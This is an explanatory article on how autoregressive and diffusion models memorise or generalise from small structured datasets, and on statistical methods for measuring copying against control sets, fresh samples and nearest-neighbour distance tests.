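# Memorisation and generalisation in autoregressive and diffusion models trained on small structured datasets

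## How the two kinds of model learn, and why a perfect fit would copy

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples and then produces new ones of the same kind. Two kinds of model are widely used. An autoregressive model produces a sample one token at a time, where a token is a small piece such as a word, a number or the contents of a puzzle cell, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, producing the whole sample together. Both kinds can generalise, which means producing good samples that were not in the training data. They can also memorise, which means repeating the training data.

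If a model trained on a few thousand puzzles, grids or sequences that all obey some rule produces output that obeys it too, the model may have learned the rule or may be copying its training data. Checking the output against the rule can't distinguish the two, because a copied puzzle obeys the rule just as well as a new one. In *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*, Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024) compared diffusion and autoregressive models on abstract puzzles. They found that a diffusion model reused small pieces of its training puzzles about as often as expected by chance, without repeating whole rows or puzzles, while an autoregressive model repeated whole rows and whole puzzles more often than expected by chance.

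Both families train on a finite set of samples, not on the rule itself. The true distribution is the one that the training samples came from. The empirical distribution puts equal weight on each training sample and none anywhere else. Researchers want a model that matches the true distribution, but for both families the training loss is lowest when the model matches the empirical distribution, and such a model can only copy training samples.

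### Autoregressive models

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a sequence x into a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is exact for any distribution over sequences, so an autoregressive network only has to output a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far (the context). Text already has an order, but for a puzzle the researcher has to choose one. Wang and colleagues read their puzzles panel by panel, as sequences of 81 tokens.

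Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one training sequence, this is the sum over all positions of −log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where q is the probability the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss is low when these probabilities are high.

To generate a sequence, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draws are. The network gives each token v a score ℓᵥ. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of v is proportional to exp(ℓᵥ/T). At T = 1 the program samples from the distribution the model learned. A lower temperature concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring tokens, and a higher one spreads them out. Wang and colleagues sampled at T = 1, so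 their copying rates describe the learned distribution.

This loss is lowest when the model's predictions after each context equal the next-token frequencies in the training set. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows this by grouping the training data by context and finding how often each token follows each distinct context. The average loss equals the entropy of these frequencies plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the frequencies and the model's predictions and is zero only when they are equal. The entropy depends only on the data, so training can reduce only the mismatch.

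A small example shows how this affects a rule. The rule is that a three-letter string of A and B must contain an even number of Bs, so four strings are valid: AAA, ABB, BAB and BBA. If the training set contains AAA, ABB and BAB once each, the next-token frequencies are as follows.

| Letters so far | Next letter is A | Next letter is B |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
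| AA | 1 | 0 |
| AB | 0 | 1 |
| BA | 0 | 1 |

A model that fits these frequencies perfectly generates AAA with probability 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3. ABB and BAB also have probability 1/3 each. BBA, the only string that could show that the model had learned the rule, has probability zero because no training string starts with BB. The perfect fit is therefore exactly the empirical distribution.

A model that had learned the rule completely would give each of the four valid strings a probability of 1/4, so its average loss on the training set would be log 4, or about 1.39. The copying model has a lower training loss of log 3, or about 1.10.

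Changing the temperature does not make a perfectly fitted model produce new strings, because an outcome with probability zero stays at zero. It only changes how often each training string appears. At T = 0.5, for example, the first letter is A with probability 4/5 instead of 2/3. Real networks do give unseen strings a small probability, because the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, never outputs an exact zero. In the linear models that Thrampoulidis analyses, the loss therefore stays above its minimum for any finite weights, but it can approach the minimum as the weights grow if the data meet certain separability conditions.

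### Diffusion models

*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) describes diffusion training as denoising. The training program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of a clean sample, then adjusts a network D so that its output, given the noisy sample and σ, is close to the clean sample. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the clean sample, averaged over training samples, noise draws and noise levels.

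Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise at a large σ and lowering σ in steps. In the simplest sampler, a step from σ down to σ′ moves the current point x a fraction 1 − σ′/σ of the way towards the network's prediction, D(x, σ). For example, halving the noise moves the point halfway to the prediction, and the last step, to zero noise, lands on it. The puzzles of Wang and colleagues consist of whole numbers, which their diffusion models treated as continuous values, with rounding at the end.

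For a finite training set, the best possible denoiser has a formula. The loss splits into a separate problem for each noisy point x, and by setting the derivative to zero Karras and colleagues obtain

D*(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where the xᵢ are the training samples and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The optimal denoiser is thus a weighted average of the training samples, in which nearby samples count for more. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, describe this as a guessing game. Each weight wᵢ is the probability that the noisy point x started out as the training sample xᵢ.

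For a training set of two points on a line, at −1 and +1, the formula simplifies to D*(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²). If the noisy value is x = 0.5 and σ = 5, the noise is much larger than the gap between the training points, so x is almost equally likely to have come from either. The weights are 0.49 for −1 and 0.51 for +1, and the denoiser returns 0.02, close to the mean of the dataset. For the same x at σ = 0.3, the odds that it came from +1 are about 67,000 to one, and the denoiser returns almost exactly 1.

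These two regimes combine over a full generation run. In this example, the run starts at x = 3 with σ = 5, and each step halves the noise.

| Noise level σ | Current point x | Optimal prediction D*(x, σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.3125 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

The point first drifts towards the middle of the data, then moves towards the training point at +1 as the noise falls. With enough steps, every start above zero ends at +1 and every start below zero ends at −1. If the two training points had come from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, a model of the true distribution would produce 0.2 or −0.7 as often as 0.99. The optimal denoiser never produces 0.2 or −0.7. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any finite dataset, sampling with the optimal denoiser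 reproduces the empirical distribution and so can only replicate the training data.

Many diffusion models for text and other discrete tokens replace tokens with a mask symbol instead of adding Gaussian noise. In the masked diffusion that Luo and colleagues describe, the noising process masks each token with probability t, and the network learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones, again with a cross-entropy loss. Generation starts from a fully masked sequence and fills in some positions at each step. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that a model of unlimited capacity minimises this loss exactly when its predictions match the data's conditional distribution given the visible tokens. On a finite training set, this distribution is given by the frequencies among the training samples that agree with the visible tokens.

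Even with a perfect fit, a masked diffusion model is sure to copy only if it fills in one token at a time, because tokens filled in during the same step are sampled independently. With the training strings AAA, ABB and BAB, suppose the sampler has so far revealed only an A in the middle. AAA and BAB both match this, so the first letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the last. A sampler that fills in both positions at once will produce AAB or BAA half of the time. These strings are not copies, but they also break the rule. A sampler that fills in one position and then runs the model again will always end at AAA or BAB.

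### Falling short of the perfect fit

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) point out in *The two clocks and the innovation window* that fully minimising either loss makes the model match the empirical distribution of the training data, rather than the distribution researchers want it to learn. So a model trained on a small dataset can generalise only if it doesn't reach the lowest possible training loss.

Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove this for diffusion models in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*. At each noise level, the training set defines one ideal denoiser and the true distribution defines another. When the two are far apart, a network cannot be close to both, so its training error and its error on the true distribution cannot both be small. At low noise levels, the two denoisers are far apart unless the training set is enormous, and the number of samples needed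 to bring them together grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, whatever the network's architecture.

Limited capacity can prevent a model from fitting its training data perfectly, but it is unlikely to do so when the dataset is small. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) gives an upper bound for next-token predictors: a model with k parameters and a vocabulary of ω tokens can fit arbitrary next-token distributions exactly for at most k/(ω − 1) contexts. A training set of 4,096 strings of 36 bits, a size that Wang, Finn and Liu used, has at most 147,456 contexts and a vocabulary of two. Even in the worst case, then, the bound rules out an exact fit only for networks with fewer than about 147,000 parameters, and even small transformers usually have millions. Training may still fail to find an exact fit for a model within the bound.

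Trained diffusion networks sometimes get close to the copying solution. Gu and colleagues trained an image model on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With 1,000 images and a very long training run, more than 90% of the generated images were replicas of training images. With all 50,000 images and a run of ordinary length, they found no replicas. The formula for the optimal denoiser is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself explain the difference.

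Falling short of a perfect fit is also not enough for a model to generalise. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, separate novelty, the absence of copies, from fidelity, the closeness of the output to the true distribution. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity. For a less extreme case, suppose an autoregressive model trained on the same three strings of A and B could use only the most recent letter as context. Its best fit would generate the missing string, BBA, with probability 1/12, but half of everything it generated would break the rule.

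How a model misses the perfect fit is therefore what matters. Marion and Wu sort the existing explanations for diffusion models into three groups: the network's capacity relative to the dataset, the optimisation (especially stopping early), and the architecture's built-in biases. For instance, a bias towards using only part of the input might lead a model to copy small pieces but combine them in new ways, while a model that misses the perfect fit for another reason might still copy long stretches. Detecting such differences requires counting copied pieces of more than one size.

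### Units of copying, and two meanings of "benign"

A unit is the piece of a sample that one checks for copying. Wang and colleagues used puzzles in which each sample is a grid of three rows of three panels, and each panel holds up to nine objects, each with a shape, size and colour. They counted exact copies of whole samples, rows and panels, and also of rows and panels reduced to a single attribute, such as shape. For each kind of unit, the memorisation rate is the fraction of generated units that also occur in the training set.

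A high memorisation rate does not always mean that a model is copying, because small units recur by chance. In one version of Wang, Finn and Liu's 36-bit strings, each string consists of twelve groups of three bits, and every group must have even parity, which leaves four valid patterns per group. A training set of 4,096 strings will contain all four patterns many times, so every valid group that a model generates counts as memorised, even if the model has learned the true distribution perfectly. There are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, valid whole strings, however, so a perfect model would generate one of the 4,096 training strings only once in 4,096 attempts on average.

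A control set makes this comparison possible when the chance rate cannot be calculated. It is a second set of samples, from the same source and of the same size as the training set, that the model never trained on. The control rate is the fraction of generated units that also occur in the control set. Overlap with the training set is benign memorisation if it does not exceed the control rate, and over-memorisation if it does. Both terms apply to one kind of unit at a time, so the same model can show benign memorisation of panels and over-memorisation of rows.

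The word "benign" comes from Wang and colleagues, who used it for overlap that agrees with the statistics of the true distribution. Benign overfitting is a different concept from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels. It means that a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well on new data. Farghly and colleagues show that diffusion models cannot do the equivalent in most practical settings. Benign memorisation only compares two counts of matching units and does not measure how closely a model fits its training data. The distinction between memorisation and overfitting also matters because a diffusion model can overfit its training objective and still generate novel samples, as *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) points out.

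## Counting exact copies against a control set

Comparing a model's overlap with the training set to its overlap with a control set tests whether the model copies more than chance would explain. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the units to compare, such as whole samples, rows and panels.
2. Choose a standard form, so that equivalent units always look the same.
3. Draw a training set and a control set of equal size from the same source, and train the model on the training set only.
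4. Generate samples from the trained model.
5. For each kind of unit, count the generated units that occur in the training set and those that occur in the control set.
6. Compare the two rates for each kind of unit.

Besides choosing the size of the unit, the researcher has to decide where a match may occur. A row could count as copied if it occurs anywhere in the training set, or only if it occurs there in the same position. The stricter rule lowers both the memorisation rate and the control rate.

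The standard form matters whenever the same thing can be written in several ways. Wang and colleagues built each puzzle from three randomly combined rows that follow the same rule, so swapping two rows gives an equally good puzzle that an exact comparison of whole puzzles would treat as new. Sorting the rows of every puzzle before comparing would catch such copies. SMILES, a text notation for molecules, has a similar problem because one molecule can have several spellings. *MolPaQ* (2026), which describes a molecule generator, avoids inflating novelty by converting both generated and reference molecules to a standard spelling with the same software settings. For diffusion models that produce continuous values, the standard form includes rounding.

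A researcher using synthetic data can generate a control set. Wang and colleagues generated 4,000 extra puzzles per rule, as many as they used for training. If the dataset is fixed, the control samples have to be held out from data that could otherwise be used for training. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, split each of four datasets at random into equal halves and trained seven generators on one half only. When a dataset is small, a model trained on half of it may memorise more than one trained on all of it.

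The split between training and control data has to be random. One benchmark for membership inference, which tries to work out whether a given text was in a model's training data, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as controls. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CheckMIABench* that a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the language model, recognised 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the controls. The same kind of classifier is a good test of any control set. When Wang, Wang and colleagues tried four versions on their own randomly shuffled split, none did noticeably better than guessing.

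### Why the two rates agree without copying

Suppose a researcher draws two sets of equal size from the same source and randomly assigns one to be the training set T and the other to be the control set C. Let X be the generated samples, and let r(X, S) be the fraction of units in X that also occur in a set S. The memorisation rate is r(X, T) and the control rate is r(X, C).

Now suppose that the model's output does not depend on which set it trained on. Then for any output X, the coin is equally likely to have landed either way. If A is the training set, the difference between the two rates is r(X, A) − r(X, B). If B is the training set, the difference is the same number with the opposite sign. The two cases cancel, so on average

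E[r(X, T)] = E[r(X, C)]

This argument holds even when the output is incorrect. A model that breaks the rule half the time, or produces only the same few patterns, will still match both sets equally often on average, as long as it would have done the same after training on the other set. A persistent gap between the rates therefore shows that the output depends on the particular training samples. The gap can also be negative. If a developer deletes every generated record that matches a training record, the memorisation rate falls to zero but the control rate does not. Platzer and Reutterer warn against such filters, because the missing records in a large synthetic dataset reveal which records were in the training data.

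The two rates agree only on average, so a single experiment can show a gap by luck. In an extreme case, a model always produces the same string, which happens to be in the training set but not in the control set. The memorisation rate is then 100% and the control rate is zero, even if the model has copied nothing. One remedy is a test that exchanges the labels "training" and "control", as in *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026). In a simple version, the researcher pools the two sets, randomly relabels the samples many times, and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the fraction of relabellings that give a gap at least as large as the real one. In the extreme case, the matching string is labelled "training" half the time, so the p-value is 0.5 and the gap is not significant.

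*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) extends the idea to models that do depend on their training data. It proves a bound for diffusion models of the form

expected memorisation rate ≤ baseline + √(1 − e⁻ᴵ)

Here I measures how much information the trained model holds about its training set. The baseline is the rate at which output averaged over models trained on different datasets would count as memorised. If I is zero, only the baseline remains, as in the symmetry argument. But the bound rises quickly, and at I = 0.01 it already allows an excess of 10 percentage points. It therefore limits how much a model can copy but doesn't usefully estimate how much it does copy.

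### Comparing with fresh samples instead

Researchers who study text often use another design, in which they compare how much generated text and new human-written text each overlap with the training set. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues applied this design to several language models in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021). For models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of the generated two-word sequences were absent from the training data, compared with 6% for human text from the test set. For sequences of more than six words, the generated text was more novel than the human text.

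The fresh rate is the fraction of units in fresh true samples that occur in the training set. A memorisation rate above the fresh rate may come from copying, but the rate will also be higher if the model overuses common phrases. McCoy and colleagues generated most of their text by choosing only among the 40 most likely words at each step, which favours common phrases. Errors lower the memorisation rate, because nonsense counts as novel.

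The gap in this design has two parts:

memorisation rate − fresh rate = (memorisation rate − control rate) + (control rate − fresh rate)

The first bracket measures dependence on the training samples. The second measures how much more generated samples overlap with a set the model never saw than true samples do. This difference is positive on average if the model overproduces common units and negative if it produces many invalid ones. The two brackets can cancel, so a model that copies and also makes many mistakes can have the same memorisation rate as fresh samples.

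*The Null Is the Hard Part* demonstrates the problem with distances instead of exact matches. The data were 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution. The "model" drew 500 points from its own normal distribution without seeing the training set, so it could not copy. When its distribution was too narrow, its points were closer to the training points than the held-out points were. A test comparing those distances gave a false sign of copying, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻²³. But the generated points were just as close to the held-out points, and a test that swapped the training and held-out labels showed nothing unusual.

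The control-set comparison detects only copying, while the fresh-sample comparison also detects faults in the model's distribution but doesn't distinguish them from copying. Measuring all three rates makes it possible to separate copying from these faults.

### Overlap between the control set and the training set

Removing samples that also occur in the training set from the control set, so that it contains only unseen samples, biases the comparison if some samples are more common than others.

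In an invented example, one common pattern makes up half of all draws from a source, and 1,000 rare patterns share the other half equally. The training set and the control set contain 100 draws each. Both will almost certainly contain the common pattern, and each has about a 4.9% chance of containing any given rare one. The last column of the table shows what happens if the researcher removes every training pattern from the control set and refills it to 100 with other draws.

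| Model | Matches with training set | Matches with control set | Matches with filtered control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, never copies | 52% | 52% | 5% |
| Produces the common pattern 90% of the time, never copies | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Copies half of its output, otherwise correct | 76% | 52% | 2% |

Only the third model copies, and only the comparison with the unfiltered control set singles it out. The filtered set makes even the perfect model look like a heavy copier, because the filter removes the common pattern. The fresh rate in this example is 52%, so the fresh-sample comparison would flag the second model as well as the third. If all the patterns were equally common, filtering and topping up would do little harm, since the patterns left in the control set would be as likely to appear in the output as those in the training set.

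The bias can arise even when the removal seems minor. *CheckMIABench* gives the example of a rare document that occurs twice in a collection. If both copies land in the training set, deduplication removes one, but if both land in the control set and the researcher checks control documents only against the training set, both survive. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) describes a stronger version of the problem. The researchers kept only control texts that shared at most 20% of their seven-token sequences with the training data, which selected the texts most unlike that data and made the two groups less alike.

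Leaving duplicates of training text in the control set can also make a model look more novel than it is. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, studied models trained on the Pile, a large text collection. Of the 1,000-token passages they took from its validation set, 2.4% occurred word for word in the training set, and a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with it. Compared with this validation text, the text from their largest model looked novel at every sequence length. They then used text written after the Pile's cutoff date as the baseline. Only 93% of the model's ten-token sequences were new, against 98% for the human text, so by this standard the model copied more than expected. A date cutoff can introduce other differences, as the Wikipedia benchmark showed, so they restricted the newer text to Reddit posts and scientific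 papers, which the Pile also contains.

*CheckMIABench* recommends deduplicating the whole collection first and then splitting it at random, which keeps the two sets interchangeable. Deduplicating makes sense for whole samples, but removing repeated parts would destroy information about how common each part is. Where repetition is a real feature of the data, it should stay. *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) notes that if the original records contain duplicates, one should expect similar duplication in the synthetic ones.

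### Calculating the expected rate

If the true distribution is known, a researcher can calculate how often a perfect model would match the training set. This is easy for the 36-bit strings of Wang, Finn and Liu, which appeared earlier with groups of three bits. In the general version, called group parity, each bit is −1 or +1, and every group of G bits must contain an even number of −1s. The researchers choose each group's pattern at random from the valid ones. The N = 4,096 training samples are all different, although the same group pattern can occur in many of them.

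Within a group, the first G − 1 values can be anything, and the rule then determines the last one. So there are 2ᴳ⁻¹ valid patterns per group and, with 36/G groups, 2 to the power 36(G − 1)/G valid samples. A perfect model produces all of these samples equally often, so its expected whole-sample rate is N divided by the number of valid samples.

For groups, the expected rate equals the coverage, which is the share of valid patterns that occur somewhere in the training set. The training set contains 36N/G groups in total, and each has a chance of 1/2ᴳ⁻¹ of being any particular pattern. The expected coverage is therefore very close to

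1 − (1 − 1/2ᴳ⁻¹)^(36N/G)

| Group size G | Groups per sample | Valid patterns per group | Valid samples | Expected whole-sample rate | Expected group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 2²⁴ | 0.024% | 100% |
| 12 | 3 | 2,048 | 2³³ | 0.00005% | 99.8% |
| 18 | 2 | 131,072 | 2³⁴ | 0.00002% | 6% |

A raw memorisation rate means little without the rate expected from a perfect model. If 6% of generated groups match the training set when G = 18, that is about what a perfect model would produce, but if 6% of whole samples match when G = 3, the rate is about 250 times higher than expected. A group rate of 50% would be eight times the expected rate for G = 18 but only half the expected rate for G = 12. The likely explanation for the low rate at G = 12 is that the model hasn't learned the rule. If it chose all 36 values at random, half of its groups would be valid by chance, and nearly all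 of the valid ones would match the training set.

The table counts a group as memorised if it occurs in any position in the training set. Requiring a match in the same position would lower the expected group rate from 99.8% to about 86% for G = 12, and from 6% to about 3% for G = 18.

When a dataset covers nearly all valid examples, novelty can be a sign of failure. QM9, a dataset often used to train molecule generators, lists all molecules with up to nine heavy atoms that satisfy certain constraints. As *Hyperbolic Graph Diffusion Model* (2023) points out, a molecule that is not in QM9 therefore breaks at least one of these constraints. Some of the weaker models in its comparison had high novelty because they generated such molecules.

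### Estimating how much a model copies

The difference between the observed and expected rates understates how often a model copies, because some of the copied units would have matched anyway. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* with a simple mixture model, devised for an experiment on hierarchically structured strings.

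Suppose that a model copies a unit from the training set with probability λ and otherwise chooses fairly from all valid units. A copied unit always matches the training set. A fairly chosen one matches with probability P_fair, which is the coverage. The observed rate is then

P_observed = λ + (1 − λ) P_fair

Subtracting P_fair from both sides gives P_observed − P_fair = λ(1 − P_fair), and so

λ = (P_observed − P_fair) / (1 − P_fair)

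For example, suppose the training set covers 20% of the valid units and 27% of the generated units match it. Then λ = 0.07/0.80 ≈ 0.09, so the model behaves as if it copied about 9% of its units, although the match rate exceeds the coverage by only 7 percentage points.

P_fair equals the coverage only if all valid units are equally likely, so Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues calculate λ separately for groups of units that have the same probability. They also count only valid units. If a model generates 1,000 units, of which 800 are valid and 216 of those match the training set, the observed rate is 27% and λ is 0.09. Dividing by all 1,000 units would reduce the rate to 21.6% and λ to 0.02. The formula attributes any excess matches to copying, so λ will also rise if a model overproduces some valid units for another reason and they happen to be in the training set.

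A control set removes the need to assume equal probabilities. Let c be the fraction of training units that also occur in the control set, which a researcher can count directly. If the model copies training units at random with probability λ, and the rest of its output doesn't depend on the training set, then the copies add λ to the memorisation rate and λc to the control rate. The rest of the output adds the same amount to both on average. So the gap between the rates is about λ(1 − c), and dividing it by 1 − c gives λ. In the invented example with one common pattern, the third model had a gap of 24 percentage points and c was 52%, which correctly gives λ = 0.5. Duplicates shared by the two sets hide copying, because the gap approaches zero as c approaches 1, however much the model copies.

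Neither version works for units that the training set covers almost completely. With G = 12, for example, a perfect model should match 99.8% of the time, so copying could raise the match rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. With 2,048 generated samples, the random error in λ would be about 0.26, compared with 0.004 for G = 18. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues chose their data with this in mind. Their strings had 16 tokens, and there were 98,304 valid ways to fill half a string, most of which did not occur in the 20,000 training strings. There were only 384 valid ways to fill a quarter of a string, too few to detect copying of quarter-strings.

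### When there are no copies

A model may still copy training examples even if none of its generated samples match the training set. If the true copying rate is p, the chance of finding no copies in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper 95% confidence bound for the copying rate. Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients, and warns that a treatment may cause side effects even if none are seen.

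With 2,048 samples and no copies, the bound is about 0.15%. For the parity task with G = 3, this is six times the rate expected from a perfect model. Such a result would rule out heavy copying, but not copying slightly more often than expected. Lowering the bound to the expected rate of 0.024% would take about 12,300 samples without a match, and even a perfect model would be unlikely to produce that many without one.

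The samples also have to be independent. Wang, Finn and Liu start from the same 2,048 random noises each time they test a model during training. The samples from one test are independent, but those from successive tests are closely related, so pooling them would make the bound look tighter than it is. Rows from the same puzzle are not independent either. When bounding the rate at which a model copies rows, it's safer to let n be the number of puzzles.

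### Common errors

**Unequal set sizes.** A larger set produces more matches by chance. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) corrects for this in a related measure, the share of synthetic records whose nearest real record is in the training set. If the training set has nine times as many records as the test set, this share should be 90% without any copying. The paper subtracts the expected share and replaces negative results with zero, so random variation can raise the score above zero but never lower it below. Exact matches have no such simple correction. In the parity task, halving the control set would reduce the control rate from 6% to 3% for groups with G = 18, but only from 99.8% to 95% for groups with G = 12.

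An invalid output cannot match a valid training sample, so a model that makes many mistakes appears novel. *Symmetry-adapted generation of 3d point sets for the targeted discovery of molecules* (2019) gives this warning about its own comparison of molecule generators, which reports novelty as a percentage of all generated structures. Repeated outputs can also distort the count. *A Foundation Chemical Language Model for Comprehensive Fragment-Based Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a model that generated 62.0 million valid and invalid strings, representing 42.6 million distinct valid molecules, of which 33.2 million were already in the reference collection and 9.4 million were new. The paper gives the novel share as 22.04% of the distinct molecules but 46.39% of all generated strings. The higher figure matches the result of subtracting the 33.2 million known molecules from the number of valid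 strings and dividing by that number. This calculation treats every repeated string as novel, even when it repeats a known molecule.

Counting only whole samples or only groups can miss copying. Suppose a model builds parity samples with G = 18 by joining the first half of one random training sample to the second half of another. Only about one in 4,096 of its outputs would be a copy of a whole training sample, so a count of whole samples would miss almost all of the copying. But all of its groups would be copies, compared with an expected 6%. With G = 3, a model that only repeats whole training samples has a group rate of 100%, the same as a perfect model, so only the count of whole samples reveals the copying.

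## Detecting near-copies when exact matches are rare

Exact matching works for puzzles and strings because they are made of a limited set of symbols. A diffusion model for images outputs continuous values, so it almost never reproduces a training image exactly, even when the two look identical. Rounding doesn't solve the problem. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each has an independent 99% chance of rounding to the right number, all of them will do so about once in 25 trillion attempts. Discrete data have a milder version of this problem. A model that repeats a training puzzle with one cell changed has copied nearly all of it, but exact matching counts the result as new.

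A sample can be counted as a near-copy if it is close enough to a training sample, but the appropriate threshold depends on the data. In the 36-bit parity strings with groups of three bits, replacing one group with another valid pattern changes two bits and still obeys the rule. Every training string has 36 such neighbours. A perfect model would therefore generate a string within two bits of one of the 4,096 training strings about 0.9% of the time, which is 37 times as often as it would generate an exact match.

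Some measures use a fixed distance threshold. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) describes a score from a competition to generate pictures of dogs. The score penalises a model if the average distance from its images to their nearest training images falls below a set value. The formula does not use held-out images, so a low average could mean either that the model copies or that pictures of dogs look alike.

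### The three-sample test

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) compares generated samples with held-out samples from the same source as the training set. The test measures the distance from each generated and held-out sample to its nearest training sample. If the model has learned the true distribution, a random generated sample should be farther from the training set than a random held-out sample half the time. A fraction well below half suggests copying, and one well above half suggests a poor fit.

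The Mann–Whitney U statistic compares every generated sample with every held-out sample and counts the pairs in which the generated sample is farther from the training data. Suppose the held-out distances are 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, and the generated distances are 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.2. The generated samples at 0.1 and 0.2 are closer than every held-out sample, the one at 1.0 is farther than one of them, and the one at 1.2 is farther than two. U is therefore 3 out of a possible 16, compared with the 8 expected if both sets of distances came from the same distribution.

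For large sets, ranking all the distances from smallest to largest is quicker. Here the generated samples have ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6, which add up to 13. Subtracting 10, the lowest possible total for four samples, gives 3 again.

With m generated and n held-out samples, the z-score is

Z_U = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

In the example, Z_U is −5/√12, or about −1.44. Meehan and colleagues treat Z_U as normally distributed only when both sets contain more than 20 samples, so the usual tables don't apply here, but the example is small enough to count every possible ranking. Four generated samples can occupy eight ranks in 70 ways, and 7 of these give a U of 3 or less, so chance alone would produce a U this low 10% of the time. With 40 samples in each set and the same proportion of pairs, Z_U would be −4.8, which is strong evidence that the generated samples are too close to the training data.

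The formula assumes that no two distances are equal. This is reasonable for continuous data, but distances between grids or token sequences are often whole numbers, so many tie. If a third of the pairs tie, a generated sample from a perfect model will be strictly farther away in only a third of all pairs, which looks like copying. Counting each tie as half a pair corrects the expected value, but the standard deviation must also be adjusted. Another option is the relabelling test described earlier, which *The Null Is the Hard Part* proves valid even with ties.

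Both groups of distances are measured to the same training set, so the training and held-out sets can differ in size. The sizes should match for another common measure, which divides a generated sample's distance to the nearest training sample by its distance to the nearest held-out sample. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) warns that an 80/20 split pushes this ratio below 1 even without copying, because nearest neighbours are closer in a larger set. In two dimensions, for example, quadrupling the number of points roughly halves the distance to the nearest one.

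### Copying in one region and a poor fit in another

A global test can miss copying in one region if the model fits poorly in another. Suppose the data form two regions, with 25 held-out and 25 generated samples in each. In one region, every generated sample is closer to the training set than any held-out sample is. In the other, every generated sample is farther away than any held-out sample. Across all pairs of one generated and one held-out sample, the generated sample is farther away in exactly half, so the global Z_U is zero, even though the scores for the separate regions are −6.1 and +6.1.

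Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and calculate Z_U in each cell. They combine the results into one score,

C_T = Σ P(π) Z_U(π) / Σ P(π)

where P(π) is the fraction of held-out samples in cell π, and the sums include only cells with enough generated samples. In the example, however, C_T is zero as well, because the average cancels the two scores again. The researcher also has to look at the individual cells. When Meehan and colleagues tested a model of handwritten digits, they found one region with a score of −8.54 and another with +3.30.

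The number of held-out samples limits how finely a researcher can divide the space. For BigGAN, a large image generator, Meehan and colleagues had only 50 held-out images per class, enough for three cells.

A model can also produce the wrong amount of something without copying it. If the data form two equally common clusters and a model reproduces only one of them perfectly, it over-represents that cluster but does not copy. A model that draws training samples at random does the opposite: it copies everything but keeps the proportions about right. A separate test compares the fraction of generated samples in a cell, q, with the fraction of held-out samples there, p:

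Z_π = (q − p) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n + 1/m))

Here p̂ is the fraction of samples in the two sets combined that fall in the cell. With 200 samples in each set, a cell that contains 30% of the generated samples and 20% of the held-out samples has a score of 2.3, so the model over-represents it at the 5% significance level.

### Closeness without copying

A negative Z_U does not prove that a model copies, because output with too little variety can also cause it, as the previous section showed. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) found evidence of this problem in real image generators. The C_T scores hardly changed when a test set that the models could not have memorised replaced the training set. The paper suggests that C_T mainly detects a loss of variety.

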